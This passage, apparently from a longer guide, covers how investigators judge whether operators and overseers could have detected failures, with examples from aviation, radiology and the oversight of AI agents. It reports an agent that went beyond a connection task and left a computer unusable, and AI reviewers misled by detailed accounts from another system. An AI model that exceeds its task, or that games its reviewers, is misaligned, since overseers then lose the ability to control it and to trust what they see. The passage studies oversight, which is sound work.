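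The assumption about timing is often the least reliable, because the problem that causes a warning may also cause phone calls and other alarms that keep the operator away from the panel.

Investigators can get a range by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If competent operators check the panel every 90 to 180 seconds and recognise the line 40% to 80% of the time, the chance of detection in time is between 5% and 20%. Even the highest estimate implies that most competent operators working this way would have missed the warning.

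A sign that stays visible for longer allows several looks, but investigators should not treat each look as an independent chance of noticing it. The officers of the Royal Majesty took about 33 hourly positions from a GPS screen that was displaying SOL and DR. If each look had given an independent 5% chance of noticing the letters, the chance that somebody would notice them would have been 1 − 0.95³³, or 82%. Nobody did. The looks were probably not independent, since an officer who needed only the latitude and longitude for one plot needed only those for the next.

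### Hits and false alarms

The recognition figure depends partly on how readily the operator raises an alarm. Many signs of failure resemble normal variation, so an operator who reacts to every doubtful sign will catch more failures but also interrupt more normal work. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to respond from the ability to tell signs of failure from normal variation.

It starts with two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures to which the operator responds, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of normal cases to which they respond. As Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, set out the formulas, sensitivity (written d′) and the criterion (c) are

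d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the operator is better at telling failures from normal cases. A higher c means that they want more evidence before they respond.

Suppose one operator responds to 90% of failures and 30% of normal cases, and another responds to 70% of failures and 10% of normal cases. The second operator misses three times as many failures, so a reviewer who examines only failures will judge the second to be the worse observer. But both have the same sensitivity, with a d′ of 1.81. They differ only in their criterion, c, which is −0.38 for the first and +0.38 for the second. The employer may want the stricter criterion if stopping the work is expensive.

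In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who check AI systems for errors. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Without that standard, a reviewer cannot tell which outputs were unfair, or whether an overseer missed any.

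Benk and Miller's experiment shows that the design of an interface can change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say something is present. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, but the type of help had no significant overall effect on sensitivity or accuracy. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those who worked alone. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the effect may be larger or smaller in professional work. Investigators still have reason to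 check what the interface suggested before they attribute a lenient or strict judgement to the person.

Counting only the errors caught can also overrate an observer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models as reviewers of another system's restaurant recommendations. Evidence of any error was always visible, and the researchers varied how much the system wrote about the checks it had supposedly made. The models together caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Half of all the recommendations were wrong, so even if that model caught every error, only about 63% of its rejections would have been right with the least detailed accounts and 51% with the most detailed, hardly better than the 50% it would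 get by rejecting everything. Two of the five models barely changed, and labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the problem but did not remove it. The study does not show how people would respond to such accounts.

### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

How useful an alarm is also depends on how often failures happen, as with the vibration gauges at Kegworth. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 runs, of which five go badly wrong. An alarm that catches 99% of the bad runs and goes off falsely in 2% of the others would produce about five true alarms and 200 false ones, so only about 2.4% of the alarms would be for bad runs. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

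A reviewer who starts from a failure sees only the one alarm that correctly signaled it, but the overseer saw that alarm among 205, with about 40 false alarms for every real one. Investigating all 205 would take 34 hours if each took ten minutes. Investigators therefore need to find out how many similar alarms the overseer had received and how many of those were real.

Even with about 40 false alarms for each true one, investigating every alarm is worthwhile if missing a bad run is more than about 41 times as bad as having to check an alarm. If a bad run could destroy a company's data, the overseer should probably check every alarm, and the employer should allow time for it. If the employer allows time for only 20 checks, most of the alarms will go unexamined however careful the overseer is.

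### Choosing a reference observer

To judge an operator, investigators need to compare the operator's detection with that of a reference observer, a competent person who may be real or modelled. The choice of observer can change the answer even if investigators agree on every fact about the event. The table applies four standards to the worked example, in which detection leaves time to act only during the first 12 seconds. The checking intervals are invented, and the 60% recognition rate stays the same throughout.

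| Reference observer | How often they check the panel | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colleague | Every 120 seconds | 11% |
| Someone following the written procedure | Every 60 seconds | 22% |
| Someone dividing their attention optimally | Every 40 seconds | 33% |
| Someone who never looks away | Continuously | 60% |

**Written procedure.** A written procedure existed before the failure, so reviewers cannot tailor it to the outcome. But it may require more than anyone can do. To be certain that a 10-second check overlaps the 12-second window, an operator would have to start one every 22 seconds. Nobody could do that for three such panels, because the three checks take 30 seconds. Investigators should add up the time that all the required checks take before they fault someone for skipping one. A procedure can also be easy to follow and still not work. In *How to Test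 for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same difficulty for regulators, who have to choose between simple checklists that may be ineffective and tests with real people, which take far more resources.

Comparing the operator with typical colleagues sets a standard that people can meet, and investigators can measure it by putting other operators in the same position without telling them the outcome. But a whole workforce can have bad habits. If most operators at a company look at their phones, an operator who does so is typical, whether or not the practice is acceptable.

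**Optimal sampling.** Researchers can calculate how often an operator should look at an instrument, instead of taking current practice as the standard. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from a result in communication theory that a signal containing no frequency higher than w cycles per second can be reconstructed from 2w evenly spaced samples per second. An operator would therefore need to look every five seconds at a needle that completes at most one cycle every ten seconds.

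Most operators do not need to follow every movement of a needle, only to know if it has passed a limit. Senders and colleagues proposed that such an observer should look when the probability that the needle is outside its limits rises above a threshold, which depends on the cost of looking and the cost of missing the event. In the simplest case, a look is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is that probability, L is the loss from missing the event, and C is the cost of a look, including whatever it takes attention away from. A needle that was close to its limit at the last look therefore deserves another look sooner than one in the middle of its range.

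The researchers tested the simpler theory on five trained people, who watched six dials and pressed a switch whenever a needle passed its limit. The table gives the results of one experiment. The researchers corrected the observed figures for successive looks at the same dial.

| Highest frequency of the dial (cycles per second) | Looks per minute in theory | Looks per minute observed |
|---|---|---|
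| 0.48 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.32 | 38 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 12 |

The observers looked at the fast dials less often than the theory required and at the slow ones much more often. Senders and colleagues suggested that people check slow dials early because they forget the last reading, and need fewer looks at fast dials because they can see which way the needle is moving. An investigator who applied the simple theory literally would therefore fault normal observers for neglecting the fastest dial.

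The theory also explains how a diligent operator can miss something. If people can attend to only one source at a time, a second source that needs attention has to wait, and the event may be over before the operator looks at it. Together, the six dials required 2.4 looks a second. At about 0.4 seconds per look, this took nearly all of the observer's time, so any additional task would have caused the observer to miss signals.

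In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the idea of complacency, arguing that an operator is complacent only if they sample a display less often than is optimal. An operator who samples at the optimal rate and still misses a failure has been unlucky. They write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

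*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In its model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum but improved over time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should have made their monitoring worse as they came to trust the automation.

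This standard is difficult to apply because someone has to supply the costs and probabilities. An investigator who has just seen a disaster may set L very high and conclude that the operator should have looked constantly. It is safer to take the figures from documents written before the failure, such as the company's own risk assessment. Sometimes the exact figures don't matter. At Tempe, the operator looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds, which was too long on any reasonable estimate.

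**Attentive-driver models.** In 2022, researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published a model called NIEON for judging whether a good human driver would have avoided a particular crash. It represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The response time depends on how quickly the evidence contradicts what the driver expected, so a car that suddenly swerves across the line produces a faster response than one that drifts gradually. A simpler model in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses fixed delays of 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. To apply NIEON to a recorded crash, someone who already knows the outcome still has to decide when an unsuspecting driver would have begun to be surprised.

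Waymo tested the model in simulations of fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona. When the model had to respond to another road user's mistake, it avoided 62.5% of the collisions. Even a driver who never looked away would therefore have crashed in more than a third of these cases, so a crash is weak evidence that the driver was not paying attention.

A model like this suits Waymo's purpose because a computer can watch the road continuously and can reasonably be compared with a person who does the same. Investigators judging a human operator can use the model to show that watching would have been enough, but only by assuming that the person was looking. They still have to establish how much of the time a competent person would have been watching.

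### Detectability and fault

Even if a failure was likely to be detected, an operator who missed it was not necessarily at fault. If 80% of competent operators would have caught the failure, the other 20% would have missed it without being any less competent.

However, the probability of catching a warning in time affects how strongly a miss suggests carelessness. In the worked example, a competent operator has an 11% chance of catching the warning in time, and a careless one who checks half as often has a 5.5% chance. Their chances of missing it are 89% and 94.5%, so a miss is almost no evidence of carelessness. But if competent operators catch a different sign 95% of the time and careless ones only 50%, a careless operator is ten times as likely to miss it. A miss is then substantial evidence of carelessness, though investigators should still weigh it against how many operators are careless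 in the first place.

A low probability of detection does not clear everybody either, because somebody's earlier conduct may have made detection unlikely. On the Royal Majesty, nobody on the last watch could have heard the silent depth alarm, but that does not excuse whoever was responsible for setting it.

Fault also requires some control over the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that effective overseers need enough causal power over the system and suitable access to knowledge about it. An organisation can appoint an overseer who has neither. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

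There are still good reasons to hold operators accountable. People depend on them to keep watch, and an operator who watches television instead has let those people down, even if the display was also badly designed. Accountability can also improve safety, although signal detection theory suggests limits. Punishing missed failures may make operators look more often, which helps if they weren't looking before. It may also make them more willing to raise an alarm, but this would increase false alarms too. It will not help them distinguish two conditions that look the same on the screen.

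Read and colleagues argue for looking at the system instead of the operator, because accidents in complex systems come from interactions between people and technology, and investigators cannot attribute them to one person's error. They cite an American road safety agency that assigned 94% of crashes to the driver, a figure that others have repeated as the share of serious accidents caused by human error. A category that covers so many crashes gives little guidance on how to prevent them.

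Aerossurance describes a British study of accidents and near misses involving railway track workers, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, recorded in 75% of cases. As with the skipped check at Cali, this means little unless we know how common complacency was on uneventful days.

Read and colleagues are right that the system should be the focus if the aim is to prevent the next accident. But someone in the system may still have failed in a duty. Investigators can find both that the display was poor and that the operator should have been watching it, if the evidence supports both findings.

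Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that hindsight bias is most acute when courts decide whether someone was negligent. For prevention, he considers hindsight a virtue because it reveals what the people involved could not have known. Investigators can then look for "but-for" causes, those without which the accident would not have happened. An accident has any number of these, including the fact that an injured worker came to work that day, so Hopkins recommends concentrating on the ones that somebody could control. By this reasoning, a warning that only 11% of competent operators would catch can be well worth redesigning, even though missing it was nobody's fault.

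Courts try to limit hindsight by judging people from their position at the time. In 1947, two patients at an English hospital were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into the glass ampoules of anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see, a danger anaesthetists did not know about at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

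Courts consider what a person ought to have known as well as what they knew, so their test differs from the local rationality principle. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though her mistake was understandable given her inexperience. An investigator explaining a mistake needs to know what that particular operator knew, but the operator's inexperience may be no defence to a negligence claim.

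Some courts have also weighed the burden of keeping watch against the risk. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) arose from a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. An optimal observer uses a similar rule to decide whether to look, but here the precaution was keeping an attendant aboard. The court found that the attendant should have been there during working hours, and it made the barge's owner bear part of the loss.

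## Testing the judgement on people who do not know the outcome

The most direct way to find out whether a competent operator would have noticed a failure is to put other operators in the reconstructed situation, without telling them how it ended, and count how many notice. The original operator's miss should not count as one of the results, because investigators see only the cases that somebody missed. Even a sign that nine operators in ten would catch will sometimes lead to such a case.

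### Designing the test

Participants need about the same training and experience as the operator, and they must not recognise the case. If the accident is well known, investigators may have to change names, places and call signs. Participants should see the same displays at the same speed, with the same alarms, radio calls and other tasks. If they only have to watch a panel that the operator glanced at between other jobs, the test will measure whether the sign of failure was legible, not whether a busy person would have noticed it.

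Most of the cases participants see should be normal. This keeps them from expecting a failure every time, and it lets investigators measure the false alarm rate. Without that rate, a high detection rate may only mean that participants react to everything. The instructions and the manner of the person running the session can also reveal the failure, so ideally that person does not know which case contains it.

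Before the test, investigators should write down what will count as noticing the problem and how soon a participant must notice it. A participant who notices it too late for useful action counts as having missed it.

### How little five participants prove

Five participants out of five can notice a sign that operators miss fairly often. If a proportion p of competent operators would notice a sign, the chance that all n participants notice it is pⁿ. For a sign that 30% of operators miss, the chance that all five participants notice it is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

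In each result in the table, 80% of participants noticed. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result.

| Participants | Number who noticed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

With five participants, investigators cannot tell a sign that most operators miss from one that nearly all catch. Twenty participants are enough to show that more than half of operators would probably notice the sign. Showing 20 cases to each of five people produces 100 answers but does not solve the problem, because all five may be unusually cautious or unusually relaxed.

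### Re-reading earlier mammograms

Radiology provides the best measurements of this kind, because hospitals keep the images that the radiologist judged. Researchers have mostly studied interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Radiologists go back to the earlier mammogram and decide whether the cancer was already visible. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviewed these studies and found that most interval cancers did not show on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight. Most of the studies classed 20 to 25% of interval cancers as missed.

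The percentage depends heavily on what the second group of readers knows. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) reports an experiment in Norway in which six radiologists read mammograms from 231 interval cancers, 117 cancers that screening had caught and 373 normal cases. The radiologists read the images both without knowing which had come before a cancer (blinded) and with that knowledge (informed).

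Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007), in *Interval breast cancers in screening*, had six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times. Twenty of the mammograms were from women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists were blinded in the first round, knew they were looking at interval cancers in the second, and also had the images from the diagnosis in the third. The rounds always came in that order, so part of any increase between rounds may come from seeing the mammograms again.

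*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises a study in which readers judged 59 interval cases mixed with 416 other mammograms, and also judged interval cases on their own.

| Study | Interval cancers | Called missed by blinded readers | Called missed by informed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* | 231 | 20% to 23% | 34% to 36% |
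| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | 24% | 33%, or 42% with the later images |
| McCann (Stockholm) | 59 | 12% to 15% | 25% to 27% |

Informed readers counted roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many missed cancers as blinded readers did. Bias explains only part of this difference, because someone who knows there is a tumour may pick out a faint sign that really was there. Such a sign was available in the image, but if blinded radiologists mostly pass over it, it was not readily observable.

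The definition of "missed" made an even larger difference. The Norwegian radiologists scored each image on a five-point scale. When the definition required at least four of them to give a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher, 16.8% of the interval cancers counted as missed. Raising the required score to 4 ("probably malignant") reduced this to 1.3%.

False alarms complicate the figures further. Ciatto's radiologists also classed 19% of the normal mammograms as screening errors, not far below the 24% for interval cancers in the blinded round. Suppose that readers who do not see a cancer still flag its image as often as they flag a normal one. If H is the share of cancers they flag and F the share of normal images, the share they really see is

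s = (H − F) / (1 − F)

With 24% and 19%, the result is about 6%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 cancers, but it shows how much of a detection rate can come from readers' willingness to flag anything doubtful. Requiring readers to mark the right place helps, but in Stockholm, where this was required, two of the three reviewers still made almost as many incorrect selections as correct ones when the images were mixed.

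### Why participants are more alert than people at work

Blinded readers still know they are in a study, and can often guess that it contains far more cancers than a normal day's work. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, gave three radiologists 242 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken before interval cancers were diagnosed, mixed with 90 normal ones. Nearly three-quarters of the images came from women who went on to develop cancer, compared with about one woman in 560 in the programme. The radiologists classed 31% of the 119 cases in the final analysis as potentially missed.

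People who expect more failures have good reason to respond to weaker signs, which signal detection theory calls lowering their criterion. A false alarm also matters less to them in a test, because no healthy woman has to return for more scans. And a test is usually short and uninterrupted, with someone interested in how well they do.

Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, tried to remove these cues. They changed the identifiers on old films from 21 interval cancers and added them, never more than one at a time, to the daily work of three experienced radiologists. The radiologists, who did not know about the test, classed three of the 21 cancers (14%) as missed. In an earlier review, which also included normal films, readers who had been told that it was a special review classed six (29%) as missed.

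This is the most direct evidence here that people are more alert when they know they are being tested, but the difference is only three cancers. Even if those were the only films on which the two reviews disagreed, chance would produce such a one-sided split a quarter of the time. The larger studies give better evidence that context matters, though they cannot separate alertness from the other effects of knowing more.

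Investigators cannot always hide a test in ordinary work, because some tests might harm people. Adding an old mammogram to a radiologist's caseload is safe, but a false engine warning on a passenger flight might not be. Airports safely test screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Where investigators can only use an announced test, they should treat the detection rate as a probable overestimate of what people would achieve at work.

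### Re-reading with AI

Researchers have recently given the same task to AI systems, which have no information about the later diagnosis unless someone supplies it. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) describes a study by Manisha Bahl and colleagues of 224 interval cancers. The AI system marked the correct site of 32.6% of the cancers on the earlier scans. It also wrongly flagged about 14% of 333 normal examinations.

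That false-positive rate matters because interval cancers are rare. If one woman in 560 has one, as in the Swiss programme, a system with these rates would flag about 240 normal examinations for every interval cancer it located.

Moving the threshold changes both figures. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish study of 429 interval cancers. When every examination with the top risk score counted as flagged, 19.3% of the cancers were both correctly located by AI and at least faintly visible to radiologists. That figure fell to 11.2% with a threshold that would recall 4% of women, and to 4.7% with one that would recall 1%. An investigator who quotes an AI system's detection rate therefore needs to report the threshold as well.

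The AI also has to mark the right site. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), AI marked the correct site in 35% of 46 interval cancers and only the wrong site in another 24%. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), AI flagged 90% of the examinations in which radiologists had made a reading error, but it correctly located only 35 to 68% of the interval cancers that were visible on the earlier image, depending on the type.

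An AI system can respond to patterns that radiologists do not recognise, so a correct mark shows that the image contained information about the cancer but does not prove that a competent person would have noticed it. The original radiologists also had not overlooked all the cases that reviewers now call missed. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers in the Swiss study, 15 had led to further tests at the time, but those tests, which included some biopsies, did not find the cancer.

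*AI Tools Show Potential to Detect Subtle Signs of Interval Breast Cancer* (HospiMedica, 2026) reports that estimates of the share of interval cancers AI can find range from about 5% to 78%, depending partly on study design. It also gives results from a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). Women whose screening used AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, against 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists, a difference of 12%. This result is only loosely comparable with Bahl's one-third, because the trial also used AI to cut the reading workload by 44%. Still, it is easier to find a cancer again on an old image than to avoid missing one in a working clinic.

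### What the pilots near Washington could have seen

The explanation of some accidents depends on whether anyone could have seen an object outside the window. Investigators can examine this with a visibility study, which shows where the object would have appeared to each person, how large it would have looked and what was behind it. The NTSB did one after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

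For *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), NTSB investigators combined radar, flight recorder data and the position signals that aircraft broadcast to work out where each aircraft was and which way it was pointing. They laser-scanned cockpits of the same models to find out what would have blocked each pilot's view. Then they recreated the views in the commercial program Microsoft Flight Simulator 2024 to see the background.

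The helicopter was within the jet pilots' windshields for nearly all of the last three minutes. For most of that time it spanned less than one degree of their view, and an aircraft on a collision course barely moves across the window. It would have been hard to pick out from the city lights behind it until about ten seconds before impact, when it appeared against the dark river. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs an estimated 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. On these figures, pilots who first saw the helicopter against the river would have been about two and a half seconds too late.

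When the controller first told the helicopter crew about the jet, about two minutes before the collision, it was some 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor, in the right-hand seat, would have had to turn his head to the right to see it. Through his night vision goggles, it would have been a dot of light among the other aircraft approaching the airport. He and the helicopter's structure blocked the other pilot's view. The instructor reported the traffic in sight, and did so again about 20 seconds before impact, when the controller asked. The visibility study can show how easily someone could have mistaken another light for the jet, but not which light the instructor was looking at.

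The crew also had access to tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision. Their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound, and other pilots from the unit said they did not monitor the screens at low level because flying took too much attention. The crew would probably not have noticed the warning even if the tablets displayed it.

To check the simulated views, investigators flew a similar helicopter and a similar jet past the airport on moonless nights and compared the images. The program had made some landmarks too bright and some of the jet's lights too dim. The bright city lights could make the helicopter look harder to spot than it was, and the dim lights could do the same for the jet. But the program left out some other aircraft, whose presence would have made it harder to pick out the right one. The ten-second figure is therefore an estimate, and an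 error of a few seconds could change whether the jet's crew had time to act.

A person who knows what to look for has a large advantage. The NTSB's report cites field trials in which traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but the spoken alert did not give the traffic's location.

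For the same reason, the NTSB's simulator sessions do not provide a detection rate for pilots who had no warning. Investigators had two airline crews fly the jet's approach and told them in advance to look outside for five seconds when the alert sounded. One captain said he looked to the right because he knew about the accident, and would otherwise have looked both ways. The crews could also hear the helicopters' radio calls, which the accident crew could not. The sessions were still useful for studying workload, which both members of one crew rated 7 out of 10, meaning intolerable.

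A short session would also leave out the effect of a long shift. The tower supervisor had been supervising for more than two hours, and the NTSB cites simulator research in which people who had worked for over 90 minutes took longer to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path.

The NTSB traced the accident mainly to problems that existed well before the flight. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the probable cause centred on a helicopter route placed close to a runway approach without procedures to manage the risk, and on organisations' failure to deal with known dangers. The article also lists contributing factors, including a blocked radio call and the helicopter's flying above the published altitude.

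### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators then had to ask whether he could have reached a runway.

That April, pilots tried returning to LaGuardia in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. According to the NTSB's accident report, investigators matched the wind, weight and flight path as closely as possible up to the loss of thrust. They planned to test both an immediate return and one delayed by 35 seconds.

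In simulations, pilots who turned back at once repeatedly landed at LaGuardia, CBS News reported. But the NTSB, quoted in another CBS News report, pointed out that an immediate turn left out the time needed to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do. With the 35-second delay, the simulated flight crashed short of the runway, according to FunFactz, a trivia website. The real flight data make that result plausible. After peaking at about 3,060 feet, the aircraft lost about 1,400 feet in 40 seconds, although it used part of that height to regain speed.

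This re-enactment tested the time to act more than detection, because Sullenberger knew that he had lost thrust. The simulator pilots had an advantage in responding, since they already knew that both engines were failing and what they were going to try. The added delay restored some of the time that this knowledge had saved them.

The choice of 35 seconds matters because a shorter delay might have left enough height to return. Investigators can rely less on one assumed figure by repeating the flight with different delays, such as 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. They can then compare the longest delay that still allows a return with the time other crews take to diagnose an unexpected engine failure. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB supported the decision to ditch.

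### The substitution test

When investigators cannot run an experiment, they often use the substitution test, in which they ask whether another person with similar training would have done the same thing. Neil Johnston, an aviation human factors specialist, proposed the test in 1995, and the psychologist James Reason popularised it in a 1997 book on organisational accidents. Reason saw little point in blaming someone for doing what a peer would probably have done.

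The test directs attention to the situation and takes almost no time or money, but its result can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose an operator missed a warning that 80% of competent operators would have noticed. If a manager asks whether a peer would probably have acted differently, the answer is yes, and the operator looks careless. If the manager instead asks peers whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake, an honest peer has to say no, and the operator passes.

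The larger weakness is that the people answering usually know the outcome. They may also like or dislike the operator, or want to believe that they would have done better. The mammogram experiments give some idea of the likely error. When experienced radiologists knew more about the cases, they judged up to twice as many cancers to have been missed, even though they had the images in front of them. A colleague answering from memory has less evidence.

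Investigators can improve the test by showing peers the reconstructed displays before telling them what happened. If that is impractical, they can write an account that stops before the failure and ask each peer separately what they would look at next, without naming the warning. Neither version works with peers who already know the case. For those peers, checking what they do is better than asking what they would have done. For example, investigators can use the logs to count how often these peers opened the relevant screen on ordinary days.

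## Records needed to review human oversight of an AI agent

To count how often overseers open a screen, investigators need a record of what the overseers did. AI agents can leave very detailed records, but these are mostly about the agent. An investigator may know every command an agent ran and still not know which of those commands the overseer could see.

### The activity log and the trace

An activity log is the stored record of an AI agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs. A trace is the part or summary of that activity that the interface shows to the overseer. Some agents take thousands of steps in one task, so designers have reason to keep the trace short, and the two can differ in several ways:

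- The interface may collapse a group of steps into one line, such as "Ran 14 commands", which the overseer can click to expand.
- It may replace the steps with a summary, which can leave out or misdescribe something important.
- If the agent uses a web browser, the interface may show only selected screenshots. A page that the agent opened and closed between two of them never appears.
- A prompt asking the overseer to approve an action may cut off the end of a long command or omit the steps that led up to it.
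- An alert may arrive by email or in a window that the overseer does not have open.

An activity log can show that evidence of a failure was available, but it gives little indication of whether that evidence was observable. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files, and its 212th step deletes a folder of customer records. The log contains the exact command and the time. The trace shown to the overseer contains the line "Cleaned up temporary files" and a small arrow that reveals nine commands when clicked. A reviewer who knows which folder is missing can search the log for its name and find the command in seconds. The overseer did not know that anything was missing, and would have had to click the arrow and notice one folder name among the nine commands.

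An agent's activity log may not show whether anyone was watching the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network. The agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris wrote that he had walked away and forgotten about it. A complete activity log would list the agent's changes, but we know he was absent only from his own account.

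### What researchers propose to log

Ezell and colleagues want to help investigators find out why an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into system factors, such as training and design, contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an input. They then identify the information that would distinguish between these causes. The table summarises the types of information and what they recommend doing with each.

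| Category | Types of information | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Developer's and user's instructions, outside information such as web pages, reasoning text, responses and actions, logs from the software around the model, timestamps and identifiers | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components |
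| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, code, settings, access to the model | Links to public documents, exact version, settings that are not sensitive | Details of training and design, a log of changes for each version |
| Tool information | Version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, errors | Basic description of each tool | What the agent did with the tool, what the tool returned, its state before and after |

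They suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation needs the logs or if the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. Their example is Anthropic's policy at the time, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage rules. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic stored nothing by default, which could leave investigators with very little.

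On the overseer's side, this list includes what the user typed and the results the system returned. Those results come closest to a record of what the user saw, but an interface can collapse a result, shorten it or place it below the visible part of the page.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what to report when someone attacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Their list includes changes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. It also separates the autonomy the design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. In their example, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a person presses "approve" before the code goes into use. A user could instead let the agent run such code without any review.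 An investigator who knows only that the company's policy required approval cannot tell which of these happened.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe a "semantic gap" between low-level records and their meaning. A log may record that a user clicked on a region of a page, but the investigator needs to know that the user clicked the approve button. The same gap affects the review of an overseer's decision, because even a log entry marked "approved" does not show which words appeared above the button.

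The third proposal is about testing agents, so it covers little about overseers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. They examined a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is good evidence that scores alone can be misleading, but the customers were simulated by computer and no human overseer took part.

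Some of their advice still applies to reviews of human oversight. They recommend checking how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before linking it to the outcome. If a warning that an overseer ignored also appears in most successful runs, it was a poor sign of failure. They also recommend having people check any labels an AI system assigns to the logs, ideally on examples that were not used to write the labelling rules.

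A reviewer who uses an AI system to find the incriminating line in a log should not assume that an overseer could have found it while the agent was working, because automated analysis makes a log much easier to search than to read. Kirgis and colleagues mention logs of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If such a log contains about 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 hours to read it.

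| Data about the overseer | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between the person and the agent | Included | Included | Simulated customer only |
| Whether a person approved an action | Not listed separately | Covered by the agent's actual autonomy | Omitted |
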